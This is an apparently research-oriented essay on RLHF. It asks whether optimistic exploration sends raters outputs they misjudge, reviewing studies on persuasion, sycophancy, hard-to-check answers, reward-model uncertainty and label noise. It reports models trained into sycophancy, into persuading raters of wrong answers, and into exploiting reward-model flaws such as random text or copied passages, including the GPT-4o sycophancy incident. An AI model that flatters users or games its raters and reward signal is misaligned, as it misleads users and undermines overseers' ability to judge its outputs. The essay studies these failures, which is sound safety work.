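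These verdicts concern one output at a time, but preference training usually has raters compare two, so an error that shifts both scores equally is harmless. Suppose a plain right answer deserves a score of 1, a persuasive wrong answer deserves 0, and raters choose by the Bradley-Terry formula. If they judge both accurately, they pick the right answer 73 percent of the time. If they overrate the persuasive one by 1.5 points, that falls to 38 percent, and if they also underrate the plain one by half a point, it falls to 27 percent. If both answers are equally persuasive, raters overrate both by the same amount and again pick the right one 73 percent of the time. A rater's bias toward some feature therefore distorts the comparison most when the two outputs differ in that feature.

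### Long, assertive and persuasive outputs

Earlier research gave reasons to expect overrating. Wen and colleagues cite 2023 work on raters who approve flawed answers that sound assertive (Hosking and colleagues) or are verbose (Kabir and colleagues). They also describe a 2023 experiment by Singhal and colleagues, in which a model trained on a reward learned from Stack Exchange votes wrote longer answers of lower quality.

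*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) provides much newer evidence, though about persuasion rather than rating. In the first experiment, participants rated their agreement with a UK policy position from 0 to 100, discussed the position by text with an AI system or a human persuader, and then rated their agreement again. The AI systems moved people 4.6 points further than elite competitive debaters did.

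The AI systems averaged 294 words per reply, and the debaters averaged 54. In a second experiment, the researchers limited the AI to roughly human message lengths and writing speeds, and its advantage over coached debaters disappeared. Because they changed length and speed together, we can't tell which of them mattered.

Unrestricted AI systems made about 37 checkable factual claims per conversation, and restricted ones about 12. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the average number of claims accounted for 89 percent of the variation in persuasiveness. When Hackenburg and colleagues put both claims and words in the same statistical model, the number of claims was more strongly associated with persuasiveness than the number of words. This is a correlation, but it suggests that long outputs persuade mainly because they contain more claims, and that padding would help much less.

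The claims apparently did not have to be true to persuade people. The number of accurate claims explained 75 percent of the variation in persuasion, less than the number of all claims did. The share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate was almost uncorrelated (0.05) with whether people felt the persuader had lied or made things up. Inaccurate claims were as strongly associated as accurate ones with the feeling of having learned a lot. A rater who reacts like this would overrate an output packed with false claims and underrate a short, accurate one.

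Assertive wording doesn't seem to explain the AI systems' advantage. They used fewer intensifying words and fewer hedges than the human persuaders, and adjusting for both did not shrink the advantage. An assertive tone could still raise ratings, as the 2023 research suggests, but the amount of information seems to have mattered more in these conversations.

These figures don't directly measure rating error, because policy questions have no agreed correct answer and someone who hears good arguments may be right to change their mind. The researchers also instructed the AI systems to persuade, which developers don't ordinarily do in preference training. When the researchers contacted participants again five to ten months later, the AI systems' effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. That decline would matter little in preference training, because raters label outputs soon after reading them,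 when the effect is strongest.

### Agreement with the user

Language models often agree with users or flatter them at the expense of accuracy, a tendency called sycophancy. According to *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (Naveed and Fain, 2026), Sharma and colleagues found in 2023 that people's recorded preferences can favor answers that agree with the user even when those answers are no more truthful. Later experiments have mostly found that people like such answers, but to differing extents.

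In both studies reported in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), participants rated a sycophantic model's replies 9 percent higher in quality than a non-sycophantic model's. They also trusted the sycophantic model more.

Naveed and Fain compared four versions of GPT-5.4-mini. One had no special instructions, two were told to be mildly or strongly sycophantic, and one was told to put accuracy ahead of agreement while staying respectful. On a test where a simulated user kept pressing for a wrong answer, the accuracy-first version finished with 82 percent of its answers correct, the one with no special instructions with 60 percent, and the strongly sycophantic one with 9 percent.

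Two hundred people then discussed contested policy topics, each with one of the four versions. They rated the accuracy-first assistant lower than the ordinary one on five-point scales, by 0.78 points for respect, 0.64 for satisfaction and 0.52 for trust. They did not rate the sycophantic versions significantly higher than the ordinary one, but the ordinary one was already quite sycophantic. It agreed with users' stated views 72 to 80 percent of the time on tests where a neutral model would average 50 percent.

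In *Sycophancy Through a Five-Level AI Response Validation Framework* (2026), people judged AI replies, ranging from critical to extremely flattering, about personal and workplace conflicts. Their opinion of the AI improved as replies went from critical to affirming, then declined once the flattery became excessive and the AI seemed biased and too eager to please.

These results fit together if disagreement greatly lowers approval, ordinary agreeableness gains most of the approval available, and obvious flattery adds nothing more or even lowers it. In that case, raters' main error is underrating replies that disagree with the user, and overrating flattery is a smaller problem. Both errors affect comparisons in much the same way, since an accurate reply that disagrees with the user loses to one that agrees.

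It is less certain whether these low ratings were errors. Opinion topics have no correct answer, and Naveed and Fain measured accuracy on one task and ratings on another. Their instructions also changed the assistant's tone when they changed how much it agreed, so participants may have disliked the tone more than the disagreement itself.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes an April 2025 update to GPT-4o, then a main ChatGPT model, that made the model flatter users, validate their doubts and urge impulsive actions. Among other changes, the update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check.

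Before the release, automated evaluations generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried the model seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought its behavior felt slightly off, but OpenAI gave more weight to the users and released the update, then began withdrawing it within days. In its first statement, quoted in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI attributed the problem to too much focus on short-term feedback.

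OpenAI had changed several things at once, so this isn't a controlled measurement. Users rating replies in their own conversations also have more reason to enjoy agreement than hired raters who compare outputs generated from someone else's prompt. But a larger trial of the same kind would probably not have caught the problem, because the trial users' approval was the misleading evidence. The warning came from a few people who judged the model differently.

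### Outputs that are hard to check

An answer with citations can be easy to read and still hard to judge. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026) argues that raters can tell a sourced answer from one that only looks sourced by looking up the sources, a step preference training usually skips because it is expensive. The paper argues from incentives and does not measure raters' judgments, but Wen and colleagues' raters did approve answers backed by invented quotations.

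People can fail to check an output because they lack time or because they lack knowledge. On the QuALITY questions, the raters' main obstacle was probably the three-minute limit, since people without a limit had settled the answers. The main obstacle is less clear for the programs. Raters used nearly all of their ten minutes, and more time would have let them write more tests, but a test helps only if the rater thinks of an input that breaks the program.

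Time limits also make length more of a problem. A rater with three minutes to check an output containing 37 factual claims would have about five seconds per claim.

In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) asked high school graduates to judge an AI system's answers to mathematics, physics and chemistry problems from India's competitive engineering entrance exam. The participants knew enough to follow an explanation but generally lacked the knowledge to solve the problems. Each saw four right and four wrong answers and earned a bonus for every answer they judged correctly.

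Some raters saw only the answer, while others also saw either an argument for it, the model's full reasoning trace (the text it generates before answering), or a summary of that trace. The rates for wrong answers in this table follow from the accuracy figures that Palod and colleagues report.

| Shown with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 61% | 53% |
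| An argument for the answer | 75% | 58% |
| Full reasoning trace | 76% | 55% |
| Summary of the trace | 65% | 52% |

People who saw only the answer could hardly tell right answers from wrong ones. They accepted more than half of the wrong answers and rejected 39 percent of the right ones, so difficulty alone doesn't seem to push ratings strongly upward. People accepted answers more often when they saw the full trace than when they saw its summary, which is slight evidence that longer text raises acceptance.

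Palod and colleagues conclude that traces and supporting arguments make people accept answers whether or not the answers are right. Their figures are somewhat more favorable to supporting arguments, which raised acceptance of right answers by 14 points but of wrong answers by only 5. With 25 people per condition and four wrong answers each, a 5-point difference could easily be due to chance.

Wen and colleagues found a much larger increase in overrating on the reading questions, about 24 points. The two experiments differ in many ways, notably in how the models were trained. Wen and colleagues trained theirs to win approval, whereas Palod and colleagues showed arguments from a model that no one had trained against these raters or a model of them. This suggests hard-to-check outputs become badly overrated mainly when training has also made them persuasive. Before such training, raters may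 reject a right answer they can't verify almost as readily as they accept a wrong one.

None of these experiments varied how unfamiliar an output was, so they give only indirect evidence about the unusual outputs exploration might send to raters. Raters will probably underrate a right answer that comes with a weak argument or contradicts the user, whether or not the answer is familiar. They are more likely to overrate an unfamiliar wrong answer if it resembles outputs that earlier training has made convincing.

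## Is the reward model most uncertain where raters are least reliable?

Optimistic exploration makes overrating worse only if it shows raters more of the outputs they overrate than passive exploration would. A method that follows epistemic uncertainty does this only if the reward model is unusually uncertain about those outputs.

Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, give a formula that helps to make this condition exact. Instead of a single score, they give each output a probability distribution of rewards with mean μ and standard deviation σ. If the distribution is a bell curve, optimism amounts to training on the reward

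μ + σ²/(2β)

where β is the KL weight. Pessimism replaces the plus sign with a minus sign, so the same uncertainty that raises an output's score under optimism lowers it under pessimism. With β = 0.1, an output with a σ of 0.5 gains 1.25 points from optimism, and one with a σ of 0.1 gains only 0.05.

The paper doesn't discuss rater error, but a short calculation extends the formula to it. Write b for an output's overrating, which is the rater judgment minus the true quality. If a developer adds a small fraction ε of the optimistic bonus, the average overrating of the outputs the model writes changes by

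ε · Cov(b, σ²)/(2β²)

The covariance is positive if raters tend to overrate outputs more when the reward model is more uncertain about them. Raters could make many mistakes without making optimism harmful, as long as they overrated familiar and unfamiliar outputs equally. If they mostly underrate the outputs the reward model is unsure about, the covariance is negative and optimism reduces overrating. The calculation compares possible outputs for the same prompt and assumes that training finds the best model for its objective.

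### Why they might coincide

An output that is new to the reward model is often new to the raters too. Raters who have read hundreds of ordinary answers learn quick ways to spot a bad one, such as looking for a contradiction. These habits may be useless for judging a proof in unfamiliar notation, and the reward model also has few labels for such proofs.

Difficult outputs also produce conflicting labels, which keep a reward model uncertain for longer. If raters label the same pair 20 times and split evenly, the estimated choice probability has a standard error of about 11 percentage points. If they split 95 to 5, the standard error is about 5 points, and an evenly split pair needs roughly 100 labels to reach the same precision. This uncertainty is epistemic, but a method such as infomax could use five times as many labels on the difficult pair.

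An imperfect estimator can make this worse by treating permanent disagreement among raters as a lack of data. In *Uncertainty Estimation for Language Reward Models*, Gleave and Irving (2022) requested labels for the pairs whose predicted choice probability was closest to 50 percent, which worked no better than choosing pairs at random. They suspect this method mostly selected pairs on which human choices were nearly random, and they note that this randomness often outweighed the epistemic uncertainty.

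*From Ground Truth to Measurement* (2026) treats labeling as a measurement whose errors depend on the item, the rater and the circumstances, whereas many methods for handling bad labels assume that errors are random flips. If errors cluster on particular items, it is reasonable to look for them among the items a reward model is uncertain about.

Some researchers assume this link. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* (2026) estimates uncertainty from disagreement within an ensemble of models and disagreement among annotators, and assumes that together they limit how wrong the reward can be. Under that assumption, a reward can't be badly wrong if the models agree with each other and the annotators agree with each other.

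### Why they might not

The trouble with that assumption is that a common bias appears in thousands of labels, and a reward model can learn it with great confidence. One standard estimator makes this easy to see. *RewardUQ* (2026), a comparison of ways to estimate reward uncertainty, describes a reward model that represents each output as a list of numbers, z, and scores it with a weighted sum of them. Its uncertainty is

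√(zᵀ H⁻¹ z)

where H adds up, over all labeled pairs, how the two outputs differed, plus a small constant λ for each feature. In the simplified version that the comparison uses, H depends on which pairs people labeled but not on which output they chose.

Suppose one feature is length, and in 10,000 labeled pairs one answer is a unit longer than the other. With λ = 1 and features that vary independently, the uncertainty about the effect of one unit of length is 1/√10,001, or about 0.01. For a feature that differs by one unit in only four pairs, the uncertainty is 1/√5, or about 0.45. The uncertainty about length would be just as low if raters had wrongly preferred the longer answer every time.

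Gleave and Irving describe a real case of this kind. Ziegler and colleagues collected 60,000 comparisons of article summaries, and the resulting model learned to copy the opening sentences. They attributed this to labelers under time pressure, who preferred copied text because it was a quick sign of accuracy. The labels already contained ample evidence of this preference, so more labels from the same hurried people would have confirmed it.

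Plain reward maximization can train a model to exploit such a preference without an optimistic bonus. If σ is nearly zero for every long answer, the bonus is nearly zero too, and length contributes almost nothing to the covariance. Overrating of long answers would then be a serious problem for preference training in general, but optimistic exploration would hardly add to it.

An ensemble doesn't solve this, because its members usually learn from the same labels. The five members in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) had identical data and differed only in their random seeds. Gleave and Irving gave each member a random half of the data, which adds variety but doesn't remove a shared bias. If 60 percent of 10,000 labels favor the longer answer, so will about 58.5 to 61.5 percent of the labels in a random half, and every member will learn the same preference.

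Novelty also means different things for raters and reward models. A tax memo may be unlike anything in the preference data and still be routine for an accountant. Random text in the middle of an answer may be new to both, but any reader can see that it doesn't belong.

### Four combinations

Both arguments describe kinds of output that exist, so the question is how often a method selects each kind. The examples below are invented, except for the random text, which comes from an experiment described later.

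| | Raters reliable | Raters unreliable |
|---|---|---|
| Reward model confident | A recipe that stops halfway through | A long, tidy answer to a common health question, with one false claim among thirty |
| Reward model uncertain | A good answer with random text inserted in the middle | A fluent argument in a rarely labeled area of law, resting on a misread court case |

When the reward model is uncertain and raters are reliable, optimistic exploration helps because it requests labels that are both informative and probably right. When the model is uncertain and raters are unreliable, it may entrench errors because it requests labels that raters probably get wrong. Biases that the model has already learned from raters belong to a third case, in which the model is confident but raters are unreliable.

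Passive exploration gradually moves toward the upper-right cell, because training makes the model write more of whatever earned high scores, including neatly formatted false claims. The SELM and XPO bonus probably favors that cell too, since it tends to amplify changes that training on the labels has already started.

Infomax and the similar rule of Asghari and colleagues favor the bottom row. They can select from either column, but because they collect extra labels on difficult pairs, they may select more from the right column.

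Upper confidence bounds and Thompson sampling also favor the bottom row, but they skip outputs that have no chance of being the best. The legal argument remains a candidate because it resembles earlier winners. The answer with random text remains one only if some ensemble member gives it a high score, which sometimes happens.

The General Exploratory Bonus favors rare outputs, so it favors the bottom row only to the extent that rare outputs have few labels. It doesn't distinguish between the columns.

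Who supplies the labels may also matter. *Sample-Efficient Alignment for LLMs* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes comparisons by users of a live product, who need both outputs to be good, from comparisons by paid raters, who can be shown a bad output if its label is informative. A method designed for live users should avoid obvious failures. That removes many of the easy cases from the lower left and leaves a larger share of plausible outputs, which are harder to judge.

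None of these selection rules includes an estimate of whether the rater will be right. Whether a rule falls in the left or right column depends entirely on which outputs are uncertain.

### Does estimated uncertainty track the reward model's errors?

An uncertainty estimate could be too poor to identify even the reward model's own mistakes. To test this, Gleave and Irving trained a model, the oracle, on a full set of human comparisons of summaries and drew labels from its predictions. They then trained an ensemble on a subset of the data and checked whether its members disagreed most where the ensemble was furthest from the oracle. The rank correlation between disagreement and error was at most 0.36, where 1 would mean that both put the examples in the same order.

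They also used the ensemble to choose 4,096 human-labeled comparisons from a pool of about 93,000. Neither Thompson sampling nor choosing the pairs with the most disagreement did significantly better than random choice. They suspect that the ensemble members were too alike because all came from a single pretrained model.

By contrast, Dwaracherla and colleagues found large savings with a simulated rater. Gleave and Irving could choose only among existing pairs of summaries, and they acknowledge that new pairs might have been more informative. Dwaracherla and colleagues had a language model write new candidates for every prompt, which gives a selection rule much more to choose from.

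The oracle in this test was a model of human choices, so the correlation measures how well uncertainty identifies choices the reward model mispredicts, not whether the raters were right. It suggests that a weak uncertainty estimator would reduce both the benefit and the harm of exploration, because its selections would be close to random.

Bukharin, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Training of Reward Models*, found that the answer depends heavily on the outputs. They trained two reward models on labels from a larger "gold" reward model, changing only the random seed. On ordinary outputs, the correlation between the two models' disagreement and the gold score was −0.05. They then trained a language model to write outputs that one reward model scored high and the other scored low. On these outputs the correlation was −0.70, so outputs with more disagreement tended to be of lower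 quality.

Part of that relationship comes from the search method. The second reward model had learned from the gold model, and the search favored outputs that the second model scored low. Still, the search resembles what an optimistic method might do if a developer pushed it hard, because it looks for outputs that at least one model scores high and another scores low.

The same method also had a success rate above 80 percent on leading reward models trained for real use. Those models gave high scores to answers without punctuation and to answers with random text in the middle. People would probably reject most such answers at a glance. This is the best evidence that many highly uncertain outputs belong in the lower left, where asking for a label would correct the reward model.

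*RewardUQ* sorts predictions much like the table above, by whether the reward model was confident and whether its prediction matched the benchmark's label. As models got larger, their gains shrank on a score that penalizes confident mistakes, which the paper attributes to greater overconfidence. These results measure the reward model's accuracy, so they can't show whether raters are less reliable on outputs the model is uncertain about.

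In *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions*, Liu, Cai and colleagues (2025) looked for comparisons that could test whether raters were paying attention. Across six preference datasets, a reward model tended to agree with the human labels when it was highly certain. This result also measures agreement with raters, which a bias shared by most raters would strengthen.

### Does it track wrong labels?

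Wrong labels seem to stand out in an ensemble when they conflict with most of the other labels. In *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II*, Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2024) trained ten reward models on the same human comparisons, which Anthropic had collected from conversations with an AI assistant. Each model saw the comparisons in a different random order. For about a quarter of the training pairs, the models' average score was higher for the output the rater had rejected than for the one the rater had chosen.

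They then had GPT-4 label a validation set and compared its choices with the original human labels. GPT-4 agreed with the human label on 16.4 percent of the 500 pairs with the lowest average gap, 54.4 percent of pairs with a gap near zero, and 95.6 percent of the 500 pairs with the highest gap. The average gap reflects the direction in which the models lean, not how much they disagree with one another.

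Their disagreement, measured as the standard deviation of the gap, was highest for the most negative and the most positive pairs and lower in between. It was therefore high both for the labels most likely to be wrong and for those most likely to be right, so disagreement alone can't separate them.

Three of their examples show how much the measure of uncertainty matters. The third column uses the Bradley-Terry formula to estimate how much the ten predicted choice probabilities vary.

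| Pair | Mean gap and standard deviation | Spread in choice probability |
|---|---|---|
| Advice on studying, label probably wrong | −5.86 ± 0.75 | 0.2 percentage points |
| Two similar questions about running, no clear winner | 0.003 ± 0.22 | 5.5 percentage points |
| Request for a singer's home address, clear winner | 9.16 ± 0.99 | 0.01 percentage points |

The ambiguous pair has the least uncertain scores of the three but by far the most uncertain choice probabilities, so infomax would select it. All ten models predict the same better output, with near certainty, for the pair whose label is probably wrong. Their predictions differ only in the size of the score gap, so infomax would provide no reason to query that pair again.

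Wang and colleagues also reversed the labels on the pairs with the most negative gaps and retrained the reward model, which improved its accuracy on the validation set. This is fairly good evidence that many of those labels were mistakes, though accuracy was measured mostly against GPT-4's opinion rather than a known answer. Language models used as judges can share human tastes, including a preference for longer answers.

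The method can detect only mistakes that most raters didn't make. If 60 percent of raters choose a longer but worse answer, the ensemble learns to score it about 0.4 points higher, so the labels with a negative gap are the ones from the 40 percent who chose correctly. Reversing those labels would make every label favor the worse answer.

### Does it track disagreement among raters?

Ordinary reward models are bad at predicting which comparisons people will disagree on. *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) studied two datasets with several raters per pair, MultiPref and HelpSteer2. Raters disagreed about which output was better in about 39 percent of MultiPref pairs and 24 percent of HelpSteer2 pairs, not counting cases where everyone saw a tie or only a slight difference.

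The test measures how often a reward model ranks a randomly chosen pair that raters disagreed on as more disputed than a randomly chosen pair they agreed on. Guessing would be right half the time. Ordinary reward models, whose closer scores for two outputs were taken to predict more disagreement, were right 40 to 49 percent of the time. Models that predict a distribution of ratings were right 55 to 65 percent of the time.

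These estimates measure disagreement among people, not epistemic uncertainty, and the ground truth in the test is also disagreement. The result still weakens one argument for overlap between model uncertainty and rater unreliability. If a reward model can't recognize disputed pairs from the text, a selection rule based on its score gaps won't pick them out, though one based on repeated labels of the same pair still could.

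Raters mostly disagreed for reasons other than error. Zhang, Wang and colleagues read samples of disputed pairs and found that more than 75 percent involved matters of taste or unclear prompts. Differences in length or detail contributed to 38 percent of the disputed pairs in MultiPref and 44 percent in HelpSteer2. Factual mistakes, made-up content and other errors contributed to 14 percent in MultiPref and 24 percent in HelpSteer2, sometimes because a flaw was hard to spot.

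This suggests that often only a modest majority prefers longer answers. A reward model trained on enough of those split decisions can become confident about the average preference. Disagreement among raters doesn't show which side is right, and it is absent in the worst cases, where everyone approves the same wrong answer.

### Errors that every ensemble member shares

Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, provide the clearest evidence of confident error. They pretrained five language models at each of three sizes, and trained five reward models from each one for each task. The 25 reward models for a given size and task had almost the same accuracy on ordinary data, but their scores for new outputs often differed, especially between reward models trained from different pretrained models. When two such reward models scored the same 16 candidates, they gave different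 candidates the highest score more than half the time.

Disagreement among the reward models generally grew as preference training moved the language model away from its starting point. This supports the idea that reward models are more uncertain about unfamiliar outputs. But the reward models also agreed on several features that training then exaggerated.

On a helpful-assistant task, lists appeared in about 8 percent of both the preferred and the rejected answers in the human data. After training against an ensemble of reward models, about half of the model's answers contained lists. On a summarization task, summaries became about twice as long and copied much longer passages from the source, though raters had only slightly preferred longer summaries or longer copied passages. All members of the ensemble scored these features highly, so averaging their scores didn't help.

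Raters' preferences explain only part of this. The human labels showed no preference for lists, so the reward models apparently extrapolated in the same wrong direction. The growth in length and copying started from a human preference, which training greatly amplified. Eisenstein and colleagues had other language models, rather than people, rate the outputs' overall quality, so we don't know whether raters would have approved of the lists or the long summaries.

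Their explanation is that ensembles estimate uncertainty well for close decisions but underestimate it far from the training data. An ensemble can therefore assign low uncertainty to an output unlike its training data. An exploration bonus based on ensemble disagreement would do little to get such outputs labeled. Passive exploration would still show them to raters, because the current model often produces them, and raters who dislike lists could correct the mistake.

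### The missing measurement

No published study appears to have measured both reward uncertainty and rater accuracy on the same outputs with known answers. Several related methods estimate how reliable the labels are. *Uncertainty Quantification for Large Language Model Reward Learning under Heterogeneous Human Feedback* (2025) estimates the reward together with a measure of rater reliability that varies with the context. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) estimates the variance of rewards using disagreement among raters. Neither method is likely to detect a mistake that all the raters make, because their labels agree.

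*Decomposing LLM-Judge Uncertainty to Target Expert Labels* (2026) studied a language model judge that predicted the distribution of people's answers on ChaosNLI, a dataset about whether one short sentence follows from another. Its prediction error was three times what random variation among annotators would explain, yet its stated confidence averaged above 90 out of 100. Neither its confidence nor the spread of its predictions indicated where the errors were.

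With the same number of expert labels, using an estimate of epistemic uncertainty removed 15.0 units of error, compared with 8.2 for a measure of total uncertainty. But a rule based on how many labels each item already had did just as well as the epistemic estimate. Error was again measured against people's answers, so the experiment can't reveal errors that people share. According to the paper, no public dataset combines many labels per item with items that differ in how familiar they are to the judge.

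A fairly ordinary experiment could settle this question. Wen and colleagues already had people judge outputs whose correctness was known. Researchers could train an ensemble of reward models on judgments like these, have it score the same outputs, and check whether its members disagree more about wrong answers that raters approved than about wrong answers they rejected.

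## What does a wrong label do after exploration has asked for it?

If exploration does send raters outputs they misjudge, the damage depends on the kind of mistake they make. Some mistakes only slow the reward model's learning. Others change which output the model scores higher, and collecting more labels then makes the error worse.

### When errors reverse a preference

Suppose accurate raters would choose the better of two outputs in 90 percent of comparisons, but random errors reverse 20 percent of the labels. The better output keeps 80 percent of its wins and gains 20 percent of the other output's, so it wins 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 74 percent of comparisons. If errors reverse 60 percent of the labels, it wins only 42 percent.

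The table gives the reward gap that the Bradley-Terry formula fits to each win rate, and the chance that most of the labels collected favor the worse output.

| Labels reversed | Better output wins | Learned reward gap | Wrong majority, 11 labels | Wrong majority, 101 labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 90% | 2.20 | under 0.1% | almost 0% |
| 20% | 74% | 1.05 | 4% | almost 0% |
| 60% | 42% | −0.32 | 71% | 95% |

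With 20 percent of labels reversed, the learned gap in scores is about half its proper size, but the better output still scores higher, and more labels make that ranking more certain. With 60 percent reversed, they make the wrong ranking more certain.

Training can then magnify a narrow majority. If raters prefer the worse output 58 to 42, the reward gap is −0.32, and training with a KL weight of 0.1 multiplies the odds in favor of that output by 25.

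Theory about uncertainty sampling, which requests labels for the examples a classifier is least sure about, shows a similar split between fixable and lasting error. In *Convergence of Uncertainty Sampling for Active Learning*, Raj and Bach (2021) prove that the chance of a wrong classification is at most a term proportional to 1/n plus a term proportional to the noise, where n is the number of examples processed. More examples shrink only the first term, though the actual error can be smaller than this bound.

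Errors can be more common on some pairs than on others without changing the ranking. *Learning with Bounded Instance- and Label-dependent Label Noise* (Cheng, Liu and colleagues, 2017) cites a proof by Menon, van Rooyen and Natarajan that covers error rates that vary from item to item. If each item's label is wrong less than half the time, and equally often whichever label is correct, the best classifier for the flawed labels is also the best one for correct labels. So mistakes that cluster on hard pairs need not mislead a reward model if it has enough labels and is flexible enough to fit them.

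But a persuasive output causes errors only in its own favor. Suppose it misleads a fifth of the raters who would otherwise have chosen the better output, and nobody makes the opposite mistake. If the better output should have won 90 percent of comparisons, it now wins 72 percent. If it should have won 60 percent, it now wins 48 percent and loses. The persuasive output has to mislead about 17 percent of these raters to reverse the result in the 60 percent case, and about 44 percent in the 90 percent case.

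One-way bias can therefore do damage even when far fewer than half the labels are wrong, mainly on close comparisons, and a rule such as infomax may select many of these. Cheng and colleagues also derive a threshold for trusting a majority. If errors in each direction affect at most 30 percent of labels, an answer that more than 65 percent of labelers would choose is always right, but one with a narrower majority may be wrong.

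Exploration also gives each wrong label more influence. One mistaken label among five changes the observed win rate by 20 percentage points, while one among 10,000 changes it by 0.01 percentage points. Labels are most informative where there are few of them, and a wrong label there changes the reward model as much as a right one would.

### Overrated outputs stay and underrated ones drop out

A small invented example shows how these errors affect which output training converges on. Output A is familiar, and the reward model already estimates its reward accurately. Outputs B and C are unfamiliar, and raters misjudge both.

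| Output | Estimated reward | Standard deviation | Estimate plus bonus | Rater judgment | True quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.8 | 0.05 | 0.85 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| B | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.9 | 1.0 | 0.3 |
| C | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.9 |

An upper confidence bound with a bonus of one standard deviation sends B and C to raters. After enough comparisons, including some against A, the estimates approach the raters' judgments. B scores 1.0, A 0.8 and C 0.6, so training settles on B, the worst of the three. With accurate raters, C would have risen to 0.9 and B would have fallen to 0.3, so training would have settled on C.

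A method that never explored would have stayed with A. Exploration improves true quality over A by 0.1 with accurate raters but reduces it by 0.5 with these raters.

The loss comes entirely from overrating B. If raters judged B correctly and only underrated C, both would rank below A, so training would return to A and miss an improvement of 0.1. If raters judged C correctly and only overrated B, training would still settle on B, because B's rating of 1.0 would exceed C's 0.9.

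Once C's estimate is 0.6 with a standard deviation of 0.1, its total of 0.7 is too low for another comparison, so the mistake about C remains but does little further harm. B, however, keeps its high score, and the language model writes more outputs like it, which raters then see and approve too.

By contrast, exploration corrects random errors. If B had scored 1.0 only because a few raters were careless, its high score would have led to more comparisons, which would have lowered the score.

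An overrated output can also prevent raters from seeing better ones. Suppose a fourth output has an estimate of 0.55 and a standard deviation of 0.4, for a total of 0.95. That would have beaten A's 0.85, but it doesn't beat B once B's estimate reaches 1.0, so raters might never see the fourth output, even if it is excellent.

Passive exploration can also end up at B, since the current model may write B by chance and raters would approve it. But B's estimate is only 0.5, so B would appear less and less often as training moved toward A. Optimism makes raters more likely to see B within a limited number of labels, as it does for C.

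### Does a wider search select more error?

In the example, raters make most of their errors on unfamiliar outputs. Even if their errors were spread evenly, comparing more outputs and keeping the one raters like best would tend to select outputs they overrate.

Suppose true quality follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, and rater error follows an independent bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.5. Rater judgment is the sum of the two, so its variance is 1 + 0.25 = 1.25, and error accounts for a fifth of that. On average, error therefore makes up a fifth of the winning output's score.

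The output that looks best among 10 has an average true quality of 1.38 and an average error of 0.34. The best-looking of 100 averages 2.24 in true quality and 0.56 in error. The wider search selects outputs with more error, but they are also much better, so it is worth doing.

A wider search lowers true quality only if the error behaves differently, for example if it is heavy-tailed, meaning that very large errors are much more common than under a bell curve. Suppose raters judge 99 percent of outputs perfectly but overrate the other 1 percent by five points. The top-rated of 10 outputs then has an average true quality of about 1.4, while the top-rated of 100 averages about 1.1. The average falls because the chance of including at least one overrated output rises from 10 percent with 10 outputs to 63 percent with 100.

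Alternatively, rater error may grow with novelty. If the 100 outputs are unfamiliar and the standard deviation of rater error rises to 2, the best-looking one has an average true quality of 1.12 and an average error of 4.49. That is worse than the best-looking of 10 familiar outputs. Raters are as likely to underrate an unfamiliar output as to overrate it, but selecting the best-looking output favors those they overrated.

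So it can be enough that raters judge unfamiliar outputs much less accurately, even if they don't overrate them on average. How much less accurate their judgments must be depends on how much better the best unfamiliar outputs are. Nobody seems to have measured either the loss of accuracy or the difference in quality for the outputs that exploration selects.

### Evidence from active learning

Researchers in active learning, the study of which examples to label when labels are expensive, have examined wrong labels for much longer than researchers in preference training have. Most of their experiments train classifiers on a fixed pool of examples. These experiments can show whether seeking out uncertain examples still helps when some labels are wrong, but they leave out how a language model in preference training starts writing more of whatever raters approved.

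Uy (2026), in *Hard Cases, Bad Labels*, compared uncertainty sampling with random sampling on three public datasets (breast tumors, banknotes and gamma-ray telescope signals). Each simple classifier started with 20 correct labels, and the sampling method selected 100 more examples to label. Uy repeated this 100 times per dataset and measured balanced accuracy (the average of the accuracies on the two classes) throughout. With correct labels, uncertainty sampling beat random sampling by 1.1 to 1.8 percentage points on all three datasets.

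Uy then added wrong labels in two ways. In some runs, every example was equally likely to be mislabeled, while in others the errors were concentrated on hard examples, those near the boundary between the two classes. A separate model determined which examples were hard.

On the breast tumor data, at average error rates from 2.5 to 20 percent, the concentrated errors reduced the advantage of uncertainty sampling by about 0.8 to 1.3 points more than the evenly spread errors did. The other two datasets showed no reliable difference. The average advantage did not turn negative on any of the three datasets, even with 30 percent of labels wrong.

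Uncertainty sampling might suffer because it collects more wrong labels or because errors near the boundary do more damage. To separate these explanations, Uy reran it with errors spread evenly, at a rate that produced about as many wrong labels as before. Performance was not reliably worse with errors concentrated on hard examples than with errors spread evenly, and on the telescope data it was better at two error rates. This suggests that the number of wrong labels matters more than their location, though the test was too imprecise to rule out some effect of location.

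These results are mildly reassuring about hard cases but provide very little evidence about rater bias. Uy kept every example's error rate below 45 percent, so each label was more likely to be right than wrong. When errors were common, this limit also left little room for them to concentrate on hard examples. At an average error rate of 30 percent, the hardest example's rate could be at most 43.5 percent. By contrast, training in one of Wen and colleagues' settings left raters wrong more often than right. Uy's paper is also a preprint by one independent researcher, and all the labeling errors in it are simulated.

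In Uy's experiments with correct labels, uncertainty sampling on the telescope data improved balanced accuracy by 1.1 points but lowered average precision by 2.2 points. Average precision measures how well a classifier ranks positive examples above negative ones. A reward model's main job is also to rank outputs, so a gain in balanced accuracy can hide a loss in the ranking ability that matters for training.

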